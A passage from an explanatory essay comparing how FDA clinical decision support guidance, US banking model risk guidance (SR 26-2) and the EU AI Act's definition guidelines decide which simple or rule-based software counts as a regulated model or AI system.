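*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical". A legal commentary in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many kinds of health care. A developer may therefore not know whether a program that predicts problems over the next three days is exempt.

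The FDA set the time limit because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. People in a hurry are more likely to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the computer did not prompt them. But people can also defer to a model when they have plenty of time. In the apartment-price experiments, participants who could see a model's weights corrected its worst mistakes less than those who could not. The exemption depends on whether developers intend clinicians to be able to review the advice, not on evidence that clinicians do so. The FDA advises developers to show the most important information first and avoid overwhelming users, and says some developers may need to test whether their design works.

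### Banking: outside at both ends

In April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software whose fixed rules are not based on such theory.

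Besides a bank's simplest tools, the guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces material such as text and images, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The regulators say they left these out because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance does cover other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts whether customers will repay their loans. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for any tool it doesn't cover.

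Whether a fixed rule counts as a model can depend on where it came from. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who has missed four payments in the past year. This rule is probably outside the guidance if a manager chose the number four from experience, but it may be inside if a program such as CORELS derived it from repayment records, because it then has statistical theory behind it. In both cases the rule is equally easy to read and the bank refuses the same customers.

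The rules are also unclear about scorecards. Staff only add up points, but a statistical program may have chosen those points. The regulators do not say how complicated a method must be to count as "complex".

Many of the working spreadsheets in Panko's review contained errors, so it is hard to justify excluding spreadsheet arithmetic on the grounds that simple calculations are usually right.

For models the guidance covers, complexity is one of several factors in how closely a bank should examine them. The regulators say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number or importance of its assumptions. Banks should also consider how much depends on the model and what they use it for. Suppose a bank has a short scorecard that approves $10 billion of mortgages and a neural network that decides which customers receive a brochure. The network is more complex, but the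 scorecard probably deserves more testing because its mistakes could cost far more. If a model hardly matters, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes in its performance or use.

The regulators also recommend that experts independent of a model's developers challenge the model, and that these experts have enough standing in the bank to get it changed if they find an error. They warn that even an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, as the Broward County courts did with COMPAS's parole score.

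Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many models or particularly complex ones.

### European Union: what counts as AI

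The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and, in a separate chapter, general-purpose AI models. Software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system is exempt from all the requirements for such systems. The main test is whether the system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the Act's introduction, the definition should not cover simpler traditional software, or systems that carry out operations using only rules written by people.

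The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes four kinds of system that may fall outside:

- **Tools for mathematical optimisation:** An example is a program that speeds up an established physics simulation by approximating part of the calculation.
- **Basic data processing:** This includes sorting a customer database, using an ordinary spreadsheet and displaying sales figures in a chart.
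- **Classical heuristics:** These are problem-solving methods that follow preset rules instead of learning from data, such as a traditional chess program.
- **Simple prediction:** One example is using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The European Commission says each system needs its own assessment, so simple systems are not automatically exempt from the EU's AI Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

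As in banking, the origin of a rule can matter more than its length. If a European court used the three-rule Florida list to predict rearrest, the list would probably count as AI because a program learned it from data. It probably would not count if officials had written the same three rules. But human-written rules don't guarantee an exemption. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they drew conclusions from knowledge that doctors had supplied.

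The status of logistic regression, which many scorecards use, is disputed. The Commission names it in the paragraph on optimisation tools, which could suggest that any system using it is exempt. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the first published version of the guidelines, argues that the exemption covers only programs that make other calculations run better. On this reading, a regression that helps decide who receives welfare is still AI. The Commission's explanation supports this reading, since it distinguishes between improving a system's computing performance and adjusting how it makes decisions.

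The council also objects to two of the Commission's reasons. One is that long use may indicate a system does only basic data processing, but a method's age is weak evidence of what it does or how much harm it can cause. The other exempts systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". In the heart-attack study described earlier, logistic regression did almost as well as the best of ten models. If regression counts as a basic rule, a literal reading could exempt all ten, even the neural networks. The Commission's examples are much cruder than regression, so it probably meant something narrower.

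The dispute has continued into the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on "high-risk" systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, opposes any exclusion for linear and logistic regression. The group argues that these methods can seriously affect people's rights when companies and governments use them for credit, insurance and welfare. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for European actuaries, that the final text will determine whether the Act covers models that set life and health insurance prices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the high-risk duties will now apply from December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built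 into products.

A broader objection is that simple systems can do serious harm. Before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition, more than 20 civil-society groups asked it to state explicitly that the Act covers comparatively simple systems. In AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, the groups cite SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, which they say looked simple and explainable but devastated people's lives, especially those of racialised people and migrants. Robodebt's averaging rule would probably count as basic data processing.

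Lawmakers have reasonable grounds to leave such software out of a law about AI. A definition broad enough to include Robodebt could also include every payroll program and tax spreadsheet, and a government can regulate harmful welfare decisions whatever technology produces them. But people are then protected only if another law requires someone to check the system.

The groups also warn that a developer could escape the Act by turning an AI system into a set of rules that does the same job. This might not work if a program extracted the rules from data, because the rules would not have been written solely by people. If it did work, the new system might be easier for a person to check than the original, but the Act would no longer require anyone to check it.
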